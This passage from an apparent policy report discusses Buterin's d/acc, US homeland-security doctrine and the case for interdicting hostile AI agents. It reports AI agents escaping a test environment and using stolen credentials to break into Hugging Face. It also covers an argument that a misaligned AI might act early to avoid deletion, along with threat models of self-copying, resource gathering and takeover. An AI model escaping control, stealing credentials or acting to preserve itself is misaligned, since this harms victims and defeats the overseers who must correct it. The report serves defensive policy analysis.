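The line between cyber and information is also blurry. Buterin puts scams and fraud under information because people disagree about what counts as a scam. For example, some Bitcoin enthusiasts say that Ethereum is one. But nobody would defend an AI agent that tricks nurses into typing their passwords into a fake page, so by his test that agent belongs under cyber. He calls scam protection an intermediate case.

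The number of domains isn't fixed. Ethereum's Devcon conference held a d/acc day in November 2024, and the listing for Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) gives six themes, including decentralized AI and brain technology. The domains are a list of places to look for useful projects, and Buterin doesn't claim they cover every threat.

### Why easy defense might favor free societies

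Buterin's political argument is that people who can defend themselves easily don't need a powerful ruler. Where attack is easy, they need a protector, and a protector strong enough to keep attackers out can also dominate the people it protects.

His main example is Switzerland, which kept its independence and its weak central government partly because mountains make it hard to invade. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers, which tend to be open and value trade, and land powers such as those of the Mongolian steppe, which had to conquer or be conquered. He hopes good defensive technology could protect everyone as the mountains protected the Swiss.

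The argument is plausible, but a few supporting examples can't establish it. Britain, Buterin's example of a sea power, was hard to invade and went on to conquer a large part of the world. Sandberg describes an older case in *Differential Technology Development*. In ancient China, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical, but they also favored an authoritarian social order. Easy defense may make freedom easier to keep without guaranteeing that people will choose it.

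### Less need to chase attackers

The d/acc claim most relevant to interdiction is that better defenses would reduce the need to pursue people. Buterin argues that a more secure internet would reduce the need to invade people's privacy, or use underhanded diplomacy abroad, to go after individual hackers. He also argues that better tools for blocking people online would reduce disputes over censorship, and that faster vaccines would reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease.

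One reason Buterin prefers hardening is that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing people. Gitcoin, which funds public projects, allocated its money according to community donations. At Buterin's suggestion, it also let people pay to reduce the amount a project received, which many participants hated. He saw this as part of a wider pattern in which communities handle rewards fairly well but leave punishment to a small central board, because punishment by the whole community can look like mob justice.

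The other reason is that governments can use tools for tracking down attackers against people who have done nothing wrong. Buterin describes how the Russian authorities let protests go ahead, identify the participants afterward with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them quietly weeks later. The same cameras could help find a terrorist, but whoever controls them decides who counts as an attacker.

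The phishing example, in which criminals' emails cost a group of hospitals $500,000 a week, helps show when the substitution works. If ten criminals each send a tenth of the emails, stopping one of them saves the hospitals $50,000 a week. Once the second login step has cut the total loss to $50,000 a week, stopping one criminal saves only $5,000 a week. The reason to pursue him is then a tenth as strong, which is consistent with Buterin's argument.

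But cheap AI agents could cancel this gain, as they could with a better spam filter. If each criminal sends ten times as many emails, stopping one criminal again saves $50,000 a week. So hardening reduces the need for pursuit only if attackers can't cheaply make up for their lower success rate. This is the weakest point in the argument, because people fear that AI agents will be cheap, tireless attackers.

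Buterin sees limits to replacing pursuit with hardening. He says that defensive technology won't work in every area, and that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor.

### The older idea behind it

Buterin says the core of d/acc comes from differential technology development, an idea from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technological development*, an introductory forum post, quotes Bostrom's later definition, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks.

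Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments and funders. They observe that some technologies reduce the risks of others or can safely replace them, as low-emission energy can replace fossil fuels. Decision-makers can therefore reduce risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, society is safer if a fast vaccine system exists before it becomes easy to engineer viruses than if it comes afterwards.

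Using the principle requires predicting what a technology will do and changing how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. They see uses for it in public research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate policy.

Unlike Bostrom's version, Buterin's 2023 version requires that a technology not concentrate power, and it focuses on speeding up beneficial technologies rather than slowing dangerous ones. Buterin didn't want people to build risky superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he proposed no specific way of stopping them, which led to the criticism he later called the most compelling.

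### Short timelines and the 2025 additions

Critics who work on AI safety said that clean air, secure software and better public debate would be very helpful over fifty years, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, society would also have to slow down dangerous work.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin replied that he is very unsure about timing and gives some probability to 5 years, 50 years and 500 years, so it makes sense to work on projects that would produce results at different times. Slow projects also give people who want to delay AI an answer when asked what the extra time is for. Spreading effort this way is reasonable, but it doesn't help much if the short timeline turns out to be correct.

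He gave a fuller answer in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He first added an axis to the program, from "survive" to "thrive", because defensive technology often has peaceful uses. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running when the grid fails and also provide cheap clean power. Pol.is, a tool that helps communities find points of agreement, works on much the same principle as Community Notes.

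He also listed ways an AI might take over the world and matched each to a defense: cyber-defense if it hacks our computers, biological defense if it creates a terrible plague, and information defense if it persuades us to trust it or to distrust each other. He matched none of them to the physical domain, although in the same essay he calls militaries the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster. Physical defense would mainly help people survive the aftermath. The list also fits poorly with the gradual loss of control that Bernardi and colleagues describe, which involves no attack.

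### Liability for hijacked equipment

Buterin is wary of regulating AI directly. He thinks SB-1047, a proposed California law from 2024, relied too heavily on the technology of the time. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules.

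He prefers liability, which lets people sue for damage, because it doesn't depend on how a model works. He would start with users, who decide how to apply the AI. If they have to pay for damage, they will want tools that do what they ask rather than independent agents that might go rogue. Some users have no money, so he would also accept holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

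His most unusual proposal is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophic. Owners of data centers and biology labs would then have a strong reason to secure them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year that an AI hijacks a data center and causes $1 billion of damage. If the owner is fully liable, the owner's expected cost is $10 million a year, so it is worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. If the owner has only $50 million to lose, that expected cost falls to $500,000 a year, and the owner will spend far too little. The rule therefore works best for owners who are rich or have to carry insurance.

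Such a rule would encourage owners to make their networks harder to break into. It would also encourage them to watch for AI agents inside their networks and remove them, which is interdiction on the owner's own property. It would give them no reason to pursue an agent after it has left.

An obvious objection is that this liability would be unfair to victims, such as a hospital whose computers an AI hijacks. Buterin doesn't discuss this case, but he warns against imposing liability everywhere, since fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

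### A pause button for hardware

Buterin would go further only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. He would then want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

One version would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the same signatures would work for every machine, nobody could let a favored army or company keep going while everyone else stopped, which addresses Buterin's worry about military exemptions.

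The signature system fits less comfortably with the rest of d/acc. Because it requires all three signatures, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That makes a pause easy to start, but it also gives each body a threat to use in unrelated disputes. Buterin accepts some central power here, but limits it by making it all-or-nothing and applying it only to large machines.

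The plan would also take time to work, because chips already in use don't have the lock. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, all new industrial chips have the lock from today, and old chips stay in service. Even ignoring consumer devices, the share without the lock falls to 10% after a little over three years and to 1% after six to seven. If superintelligence is five years away, a pause that deep would be possible only if governments acted almost immediately.

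Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so the delay is useful only if people use it to build defenses.

### Technologies that serve both sides

Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably classify technologies as offensive or defensive, because most can serve both purposes. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a country that withholds it can let people elsewhere die. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although that can be tricky too.

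Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear. He compares "defense" with "freedom", a word that people argue about but still find useful. He is most cautious about military technology, because an engineer who builds weapons to help Ukraine can't control who uses them in the next war.

A tool that helps both attackers and defenders can help defenders more. If attackers and programmers both have an AI that finds every bug, programmers can run it before they release their software, leaving attackers nothing to find. This depends on defenders using the tool first and being able to fix what it finds. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that human bodies are not as easy to change as software.

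People can also abuse the label. An AI company could describe whatever it already does as defensive. Buterin has seen this happen with his own ideas at Ethereum, where he estimated that people changed about 10% of what they did and redescribed the other 90%. Any ideology has this problem, as he noted, but a funder who wants to support d/acc still has to check what a project actually does.

### Whether strong domains can make up for weak ones

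Wiblin put to Buterin a harder objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, that AI will probably speed up research in every direction at once. If just one direction gives attackers a decisive advantage, that could cause human extinction, however good the defenses are elsewhere.

Buterin replied that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He also said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out disasters in which an AI hacks its way to power.

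Which of them is right depends on how the attack works. Suppose a catastrophe could come through any of the four domains, and each defense independently has a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is about 81%. If the biological defense has only a 50% chance, the overall figure falls to about 43%, and making the other three perfect raises it only to 50%. Dai is right in this case, because an attacker can choose the weakest domain.

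Now suppose that an AI can make a pathogen only by first hacking into a laboratory. A catastrophe then requires both defenses to fail, so if cyber-defense fails 5% of the time and biological defense 50%, it happens 2.5% of the time. In this case Buterin is right. But he also noted in 2023 that anyone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a lab and receive the result within five days. An AI with money might not need to hack anything, so his example suggests that cybersecurity would offer limited protection against plagues unless labs also screened their orders.

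Buterin granted that the transition could be dangerous even if defense wins in the end. Rapid jumps in technology upset old balances of power, and some people will try to take advantage.

Nielsen's main worry, which is similar to Dai's, is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are simple to make and could destroy civilization, but that we don't yet know how to make. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks the only workable policy is probably to avoid learning them, and d/acc offers no way of doing that. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he was open to slowing down specific fields if the need became clear over the next decade, but he had no rule for choosing them. Slowing down only the fields that look dangerous could also miss a recipe that comes from a field that looks safe.

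### Who would pay

People who agree with Buterin about what to build still have to fund it. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, so markets undersupply it, which is also why resilience lacks funding. Covid vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks exactly how d/acc would change the market.

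Much of Buterin's own funding came from a windfall in 2021, when he received a huge number of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. He gave a large part of them to a Covid relief group in India, expecting it to get at most $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. Some of this went to Balvi, which funds work on airborne disease, including vaccines, air filtering and early detection, and requires the results to be open source (free for anyone to use and modify).

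Private investors have shown some interest. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, launched a program for defensive technology, offering twelve weeks of living expenses in exchange for the option to invest $250,000. This kind of funding suits products that customers will buy, such as security software, better than it suits clean air in public buildings, which benefits everyone who enters.

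In the 2025 essay, Buterin proposed "deep funding" to support projects without a business model. People find it hard to say how much a project is worth to humanity, so jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two software tools contributed more to a third. AI models then compete to make the thousands of comparisons that jurors have no time for, and the system combines the models whose answers best match the jurors'. This could help divide a budget sensibly, but the money has to come from elsewhere. Buterin also acknowledged that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary.

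## Homeland security: sorting defenses by mission

Buterin's domains help funders decide what to build. Governments also have to decide who will do what when something goes wrong, and what training and equipment those people will need. US homeland-security doctrine, the official guidance agencies use to plan and train, therefore sorts defenses by mission, the job that a group of measures does.

The central document is the *National Preparedness Goal* (2015), now in its second edition. It applies to states, cities, tribes, companies, charities and households as well as federal agencies. It mentions cyberattacks repeatedly but never mentions AI.

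### One scheme for terrorists and hurricanes

*National Preparedness* (Reese and Stienstra, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, traces the scheme to the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2003, after the attacks, President George W. Bush issued a directive on preparing for terrorism and other emergencies. The poor response to Katrina in 2005 led Congress to pass a law the next year that requires the president to set a national preparedness goal. President Obama's 2011 directive, PPD-8, led to the present scheme, which has to work for both terrorism and natural disasters.

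Homeland security agencies plan around capabilities rather than particular events. Suppose a coastal town wants to be able to evacuate half its people before a hurricane but has only enough buses for 20%. Buses for the other 30% would also be useful after a chemical spill. By 2021 the Department of Homeland Security had given out more than $53 billion in grants for building capabilities. Some of these grants require the recipient to complete a risk assessment first, so defenses against a threat left out of the assessment are less likely to be funded.

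### Five missions and 32 capabilities

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that deals with disasters, lists the 32 "core capabilities" and the missions they belong to. The table summarizes the missions, with counts from FEMA's list.

| Mission | Its job | Covers | Number of capabilities | Capabilities that only this mission has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoid, prevent or stop an act of terrorism | Imminent terrorist threats | 7 | Forensics and attribution |
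| Protection | Secure the country against terrorism and disasters | All hazards | 11 | Five, including cybersecurity, access control and physical barriers |
| Mitigation | Lessen the impact of disasters on life and property | All hazards | 7 | Four, including community resilience and long-term vulnerability reduction |
| Response | Save lives, protect property and meet basic needs after an incident | All hazards | 15 | Eleven, including firefighting, rescue and emergency medicine |
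| Recovery | Help affected communities recover | All hazards | 8 | Four, including housing and economic recovery |

The counts add up to 48 because some capabilities belong to more than one mission. Planning, public information and operational coordination belong to all five. Intelligence sharing, interdiction, and search and detection belong to both prevention and protection. Infrastructure repair belongs to both response and recovery. The other 25 capabilities belong to one mission each.

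An electrical substation shows how the missions differ. Arresting a terrorist on his way to blow it up is prevention. A fence and a guard are protection, and changing the grid so that fewer homes lose power when one substation fails is mitigation. Bringing generators to hospitals after the explosion is response, and rebuilding the local economy is recovery.

Protection and mitigation are the easiest missions to confuse because both go on every day, before anything happens. According to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness, the purpose of protection is to provide security and deter threats, whereas mitigation builds resilience. A fence around a substation protects it by keeping a bomber out. Changing the grid so that it can better withstand the loss of the substation is mitigation, and would help just as much if a storm destroyed it.

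The number of capabilities in a mission is a poor guide to its importance. Response has twice as many as prevention, but "housing" and "operational communications" each count as one capability, whatever they cost. Some capabilities also have targets that are easier to check than others. One mitigation target is that the 100 largest metropolitan areas complete a risk assessment, while a prevention target is to "maximize" the ability to intercept certain people and cargo, without specifying what level would be enough.

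### Why prevention stands apart

In the Goal, prevention is the only mission that does not cover all hazards. It applies to imminent terrorist threats, including attacks already under way and follow-on attacks. A threat is imminent when intelligence warns of something credible, specific and impending, such as a report that a named group plans to bomb a port tomorrow. The port's permanent cameras belong to protection because they guard against the general possibility that somebody might attack one day.

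Prevention is a separate mission partly because people can stop a terrorist but not a hurricane. When a hurricane comes, they can only evacuate, strengthen buildings and help survivors. The four other missions therefore have to work even when nobody can prevent the event.

Another reason is that a terrorist may react to the defense. HSToday's *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations During Left of Boom* observes that public warnings don't affect natural disasters, but visible preparations could alert a terrorist and spoil the attempt to catch him. "Left of boom" is jargon for the time before an attack.

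Suppose, with invented numbers, that police who work quietly have an 80% chance of stopping a bombing that would injure 100 people. The expected number of injuries is 20% × 100, or 20. Openly closing streets and setting up field hospitals would halve the injuries if the bomb went off, but it could also alert the plotters. If that cut the chance of stopping them to 50%, the expected number would rise to 50% × 50, or 25, and preparing openly would be worse. If the chance fell only to 70%, the expected number would be 30% × 50, or 15, and preparing openly would be better.

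Each mission has a public framework describing who does what, and a more detailed federal operational plan. Reese and Stienstra report that the prevention plan is kept off unclassified systems for national security reasons, while the operational plans for the other four missions are public. According to the *Overview of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2016), the prevention plan covers law enforcement, investigation and intelligence. The people who do this work are mostly not the ones who distribute food and water after a flood.

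The doctrine reserves prevention for terrorism, so it doesn't sort threats simply by whether people can stop them. Police can stop a criminal gang in the middle of an attack on a hospital's computers, but this counts as protection unless the attack is terrorism. The *National Prevention Framework* (2013) notes that it doesn't cover everything the country does against terrorism either. The narrow definition gives agencies a clear signal to drop other work and act, but it also leaves most of the attackers whom police could stop outside the prevention mission.

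### Interdiction and the capabilities it needs

The capability FEMA calls "Interdiction and Disruption" comes close to this report's definition of interdiction. FEMA defines the capability as the ability to "delay, divert, intercept, halt, apprehend, or secure threats and/or hazards."

The capability has different targets in each of its two missions. Under prevention, the targets include intercepting people, vehicles and cargo linked to an imminent terrorist threat, making weapons of mass destruction safe, cutting off terrorists' money and supplies, and carrying out tactical operations against terrorists. Under protection, they cover terrorist and criminal activity that threatens the country's security, and include intercepting dangerous materials, such as the ingredients for a chemical weapon.

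Three other capabilities supply the knowledge of the attacker that interdiction needs:

- Intelligence and information sharing gets a warning to the people who can use it. A chemical supplier might report a strange order to the police, who pass it to federal investigators.
- Screening, search and detection locates the threat, for example by finding the van that holds the chemicals.
- Forensics and attribution works out where the attack came from and how the attackers prepared it. Analysts might trace a detonator to a second cell and stop its attack too.

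Prevention and protection share the first two, but forensics and attribution belongs only to prevention, and its definition refers to terrorist acts. Protection therefore includes interdicting criminals but not the matching capability for identifying them. The Goal does not stop the FBI from investigating ordinary crimes, which it does routinely, but the mismatch affects people who use the list to decide what to build. A state planner working on cybercrime, for example, would find no attribution target to meet.

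Cybersecurity, one of the protection capabilities, partly fills this gap. Its targets include detecting malicious activity and conducting technical and investigative operations against those responsible, which amounts to interdiction. A planner looking for ways to stop a hostile program could easily miss these targets because they appear in the same entry as standards for keeping records secure.

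### Britain's version: Pursue

Britain's counterterrorism strategy, CONTEST, has four strands, including a separate one for going after attackers. Prevent aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Pursue aims to stop attacks by investigating suspects, disrupting plots and prosecuting those involved. Protect makes targets harder to attack, and Prepare reduces the impact of attacks that succeed.

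Pursue is broader than the American prevention mission, since investigators can spend years on a network before any attack is imminent. It is also more visible. Because it is one of the strategy's four headings, readers can see that going after attackers is a main job and can ask who does it and with what budget. In the American scheme, interdiction is one of seven capabilities in one mission and one of eleven in another. This difference is weak evidence of which country is better at catching terrorists, because police and intelligence agencies don't need a heading to do their work.

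Unlike the American scheme, the British one has no "recovery" strand. It deals only with terrorism, so it doesn't need to cover floods. That narrow scope is also its main limitation for AI, because neither Pursue nor American prevention covers an AI agent that steals money from hospitals.

Britain lists wider dangers in its National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven new entries, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked them to the spread of more sophisticated AI. Adding a threat to the register is meant to help people prepare for it, but does not make anyone responsible for pursuing the attackers.

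### The same words with other meanings

Someone who moves between homeland security, climate policy and AI will meet familiar words with different meanings. The worst are "prevention" and "mitigation".

| Word | In US homeland security | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stopping an imminent act of terrorism | In AI safety, keeping a system from becoming dangerous in the first place; in CONTEST, keeping people from becoming terrorists |
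| Mitigation | Lessening the impact of disasters | In climate policy, cutting emissions; in AI, almost any safeguard, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests |
| Response | Mainly helping people after an incident | In cybersecurity, also containing an intruder and removing it from the network |
| Resilience | Adapting to change, withstanding disruption and recovering quickly | For Bernardi and colleagues, a society's capacity to adapt |

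FEMA would class a wall against rising seas as mitigation, while a climate negotiator would call it adaptation. The negotiator would call a solar farm mitigation, but FEMA would have little reason to unless the farm kept power on in a disaster. Adding up the "mitigation" spending in both kinds of budget would therefore give a meaningless total.

"Prevention" can cause worse confusion, because AI safety researchers and American counterterrorism officials apply the word to different stages of a threat. Suppose an AI agent has escaped its owner's control and investigators learn that it will attack a power grid tonight. An AI safety researcher would say that prevention has failed, while an American counterterrorism official would say that the prevention mission is just starting, if the case counted as terrorism at all. The British use of "Prevent" is closer to the researcher's, since keeping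 a person from turning to violence resembles keeping an AI system from developing hostile goals.

The two uses of "response" differ on whether it includes interdiction. When a security team finds an intruder in a hospital's network, disconnecting the infected machines is a normal part of incident response. In the homeland-security scheme, the response mission has fifteen capabilities, and interdiction isn't one of them. The closest, on-scene security and law enforcement, is meant to keep disaster areas and rescue workers safe. If an attack continues after the first damage, stopping the attacker still falls under prevention or protection, while response covers helping the victims.

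### Human attackers, borders and warrants

The 2015 edition of the Goal was written with human enemies in mind. Under its definition, terrorism must break criminal law and be dangerous to human life or potentially destructive to critical infrastructure. It must also appear intended to intimidate or coerce the public or a government, or to affect a government's conduct through mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

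The agent that sends phishing emails to hospitals would fail this test, because it is after passwords and money. An agent that shut down dozens of hospitals while trying to take over their computers would cause enough damage, but it might also fail, because the shutdown might be only a side effect. It would also be unclear whether the agent had committed a crime, since criminal law usually depends on a person's state of mind.

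The word "appear" makes the definition somewhat flexible. In the first hours of such an attack, investigators might reasonably suspect a terrorist group and use all the resources of the prevention mission. If they then found that no person was behind it, the attack would be just as dangerous but would fit the definition less well. An official could stretch the definition in an emergency, but it would be better to decide beforehand whether it covers such attacks.

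The other missions don't have this problem. In the Goal, "all hazard" covers cyber incidents and industrial accidents along with terrorism and natural disasters, so hospitals could get help to protect themselves and recover whether the harm came from a person, a program or a software fault. The doctrine therefore provides a much better basis for helping the victims of a rogue AI agent than for stopping the agent.

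The mission framework also assumes that threats have a location and often cross a border. The main interdiction target under prevention covers land, air and sea, and aims to keep people and cargo out of the country or stop an incident inside it. An AI agent running on rented servers in three countries has no cargo to inspect, and its emails cross borders in seconds. But the focus on location is more an emphasis than a strict limit, since two other targets apply in "all environments" and planners are supposed to consider cyber preparedness in every mission.

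Legal authority is a harder problem, because the doctrine describes what agencies should be able to do but doesn't give them the power to do it. A court may let investigators seize a server in Ohio, but for a server abroad they would usually need help from another government or from the company that owns it. If each request took a week and the agent moved to a new server every day, it would always be gone before investigators could seize the machine.

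Speed is a problem even inside the United States. The prevention mission begins with a warning, after which people share the intelligence, agree on a plan and act. That can work against plotters who need weeks to buy chemicals, but an agent could send its thousand emails within minutes of choosing a target. Unless the technical means and the permission to stop it were already in place, the first practical chance to do so would come after the attack had begun.

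### What has changed since March 2025

On March 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, that made states, local governments and individuals more responsible for preparedness. It gave officials 240 days to review national preparedness policies, including PPD-8, and recommend how to revise or replace them. The order did not amend the Goal. That month, FEMA made what it called minor administrative updates to the Goal's text to comply with executive orders, but kept the five missions and 32 capabilities.

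The order also told officials to move away from the all-hazards approach. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published about a year after the order's deadline, goes further and says this approach "has reached the limit of its utility." Its new "National Resilience Goal" is that no adversary or hazard should be able to hold the country or its core interests at risk. The strategy doesn't mention the National Preparedness Goal, so the government now has two goals with similar names and no published account of how they fit together. The president could revise the older one, but the 2006 law still requires him to have a preparedness goal.

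Moving away from all-hazards planning could affect how officials prepare for AI threats. All-hazards planning covers new threats without anyone having to name them, because a hospital can use the same backup generators whatever cuts the power. The new approach puts money where officials can show the largest reduction in risk. That is sensible for floods, which have long records, but rogue AI agents have a short one. The strategy also warns against basing decisions on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios," and an official who thought that phrase described rogue agents could leave them out of planning.

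The planned National Risk Register, which the 2025 order also required, could include them. Under the order, it should cover "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. An agent that escapes its owner's control through a mistake is not a natural risk, and it may not be a malign one if that word requires a person with bad intentions. The register's compilers could easily read the phrase broadly enough to cover such an agent, but the wording does not require them to.

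A council that reviewed FEMA approved its final report in May 2026. Its main recommendations, as summarized by Congressional Research Service analysts, dealt with matters such as staffing, flood insurance and disaster payments, and none would alter the five missions. In September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as coordinating the emergency services so that people and property are safe and essential work can go on (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). This definition is closest to the response mission. If FEMA kept strictly to it, the agency might do less of the long-term work that the Goal calls mitigation.

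This planning has largely left out AI agents. The new strategy treats AI as a technology for the country to build and adopt, not as a possible attacker. FEMA's 2019 national risk assessment identified earthquakes, pandemics, biological attacks, nuclear devices and space weather as events that would strain the country, and included cybersecurity and drones among the emerging risks. The law requires a national exercise at least every two years. Reese and Stienstra list a hurricane exercise for 2018, a cybersecurity exercise for 2020 that FEMA canceled because of Covid, and an earthquake exercise planned for 2022. RAND, a research organization, has run an exercise on a rogue-AI attack, but it was not part of FEMA's national series.

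The White House began to link AI more directly to infrastructure protection in November 2026. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report, describes a plan to put federal cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The announcement cited the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, as part of the effort to protect infrastructure. It also described work with technology companies to test advanced AI models and find security weaknesses before attackers do. These measures mostly harden targets, and the report mentions no plan for tracking down an AI agent.

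The administration aims its more aggressive measures at people. Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) reproduces a list of the administration's claimed cybersecurity achievements, including seizing hacking platforms backed by the Chinese state, charging 12 Chinese hackers and officers, and allowing vetted American companies to pursue foreign cybercriminal networks under federal oversight. Seizing a platform can stop software as well as the people who run it, so some of these methods might work against a rogue AI agent.

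## The case for actively stopping hostile AI agents

The argument for interdiction against AI agents starts from the fact that seizing a server stops whatever is running on it, while a better spam filter leaves the sender free to try again.

An AI agent that sends phishing emails to hospitals can easily send another when one is blocked, and it can learn from each attempt which wording gets past the filter. If it can copy itself, it can attack many hospitals at once, and if it can earn or steal money, it can rent the computers it needs to keep going. The hospitals have to protect every account for as long as any copy runs, while the agent needs only one password to get in. Finding the agent and switching off every copy ends all its future attacks, including those on hospitals with poor security.

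Human criminals also retry and learn, but skilled ones are scarce. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main obstacle to achieving strategic results with cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage. If he is right, some poorly protected systems may have stayed safe only because no expert had time for them.

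### Which steps are assumptions

Some of these steps have much better support than others. Agents ordinarily retry when they fail. The claim that they learn from failure is partly established, since an agent can adjust its approach within a task. But it needs a stored record to carry a lesson over to the next task, and it learns little from a filter that silently discards emails.

Agents' ability to copy themselves is more doubtful, since Bengio and colleagues found that models could not yet do it reliably as of December 2025. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, so there is no single computer to unplug. But the companies' staff manage those copies and can shut them down. They might not be able to shut down copies that an agent had made for itself.

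The idea that agents could gather resources is also mostly a forecast. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, says an agent could rent computing power from a cloud company or run on machines without their owners' knowledge. He says it could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

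The closest real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the test environment's security was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Whether the agents were following their training makes little difference to the victim, because a hospital would lose the same passwords even if an agent had no goals of its own. The lax security matters more, because an agent that escapes from a badly secured test may not be able to keep itself running outside it.

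Copying also makes interdiction less effective. If an agent has a thousand copies around the world, seizing a server that runs one of them leaves the rest running. Interdiction therefore has its clearest advantage over hardening when an agent is persistent but runs in only a few places. An agent that can copy itself freely would be very hard to stop by either method.

The earliest rogue agents may be easier to stop than later ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a misaligned AI might act before it was strong enough to succeed, because it expected its developers to delete it or overestimated its chances. This is a reason to have the means of interdiction ready soon. It is a weaker argument against hardening, since good security also stops weak agents most easily.

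### From closing an account to shutting down a network

Interdiction measures vary widely in severity. The table orders them roughly by how much they could harm people other than the attacker.

| Measure | Effect on the agent | Who else it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Close an email, payment or cloud account | Removes one tool or source of money | The real owner, if the agent had stolen the account or the company made a mistake |
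| Seize or disconnect a server | Stops the copies running on it | Other customers who share the machine |
| Isolate a network or cut power to a data center | Stops every copy in one place | All the data center's customers |
| Send defensive AI into machines the agent has taken over | Deletes the agent or uses up its computing power | The machines' owners, and others if the defensive AI gets out of control |
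| Sabotage or bomb a data center in another country | Damages the hardware it needs | Workers, customers and, if war follows, both countries |
| Shut down large parts of the internet | Hinders copying and coordination | Almost everybody |
| Explode nuclear weapons at high altitude | May damage electronics and power supplies | Everybody below, and more if other countries retaliate |

The order isn't strict. A defensive AI that stays inside its owner's network is much milder than a power cut at a data center. A severe measure may also work less well than a mild one. If an agent pays for its servers with a single account, closing that account could be enough to stop it.

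Defenders also need to be surer that they have the right target when the response is more severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company hosts a million AI agents and ten of them are rogue. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 honest agents. Fewer than 1% of the flagged agents are rogue. If the company pauses all the flagged agents for an hour while its staff check them, about 1,000 customers lose an hour's work. If it sent the police to every flagged customer's address, it would do far more harm to stop the same nine rogue agents.

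Advocates can answer the worry about mistaken attribution by starting with measures that are easy to reverse. For example, a company can pause an agent before anyone knows who launched it. This answer is weaker when a flagged agent is helping to run a hospital, or when a fast attack leaves no time for milder measures.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven two-hour war games run between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as government policymakers while China exploited Americans' distrust of AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond quickly enough for their decisions to be useful. The attacker was a state, so the games don't test how well officials could identify a rogue agent. But an agent could act faster than the campaign in the games, and its owner might not know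 what it was doing.

### Bostrom's preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for interdiction, although he wants to stop people rather than AI agents. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls (beneficial technologies) and some gray ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

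His main example is an alternative history in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't collect all the glass and batteries, and scientists would keep rediscovering the method, so somebody would eventually use a bomb.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks the evidence doesn't allow anyone to be confident that it is false.

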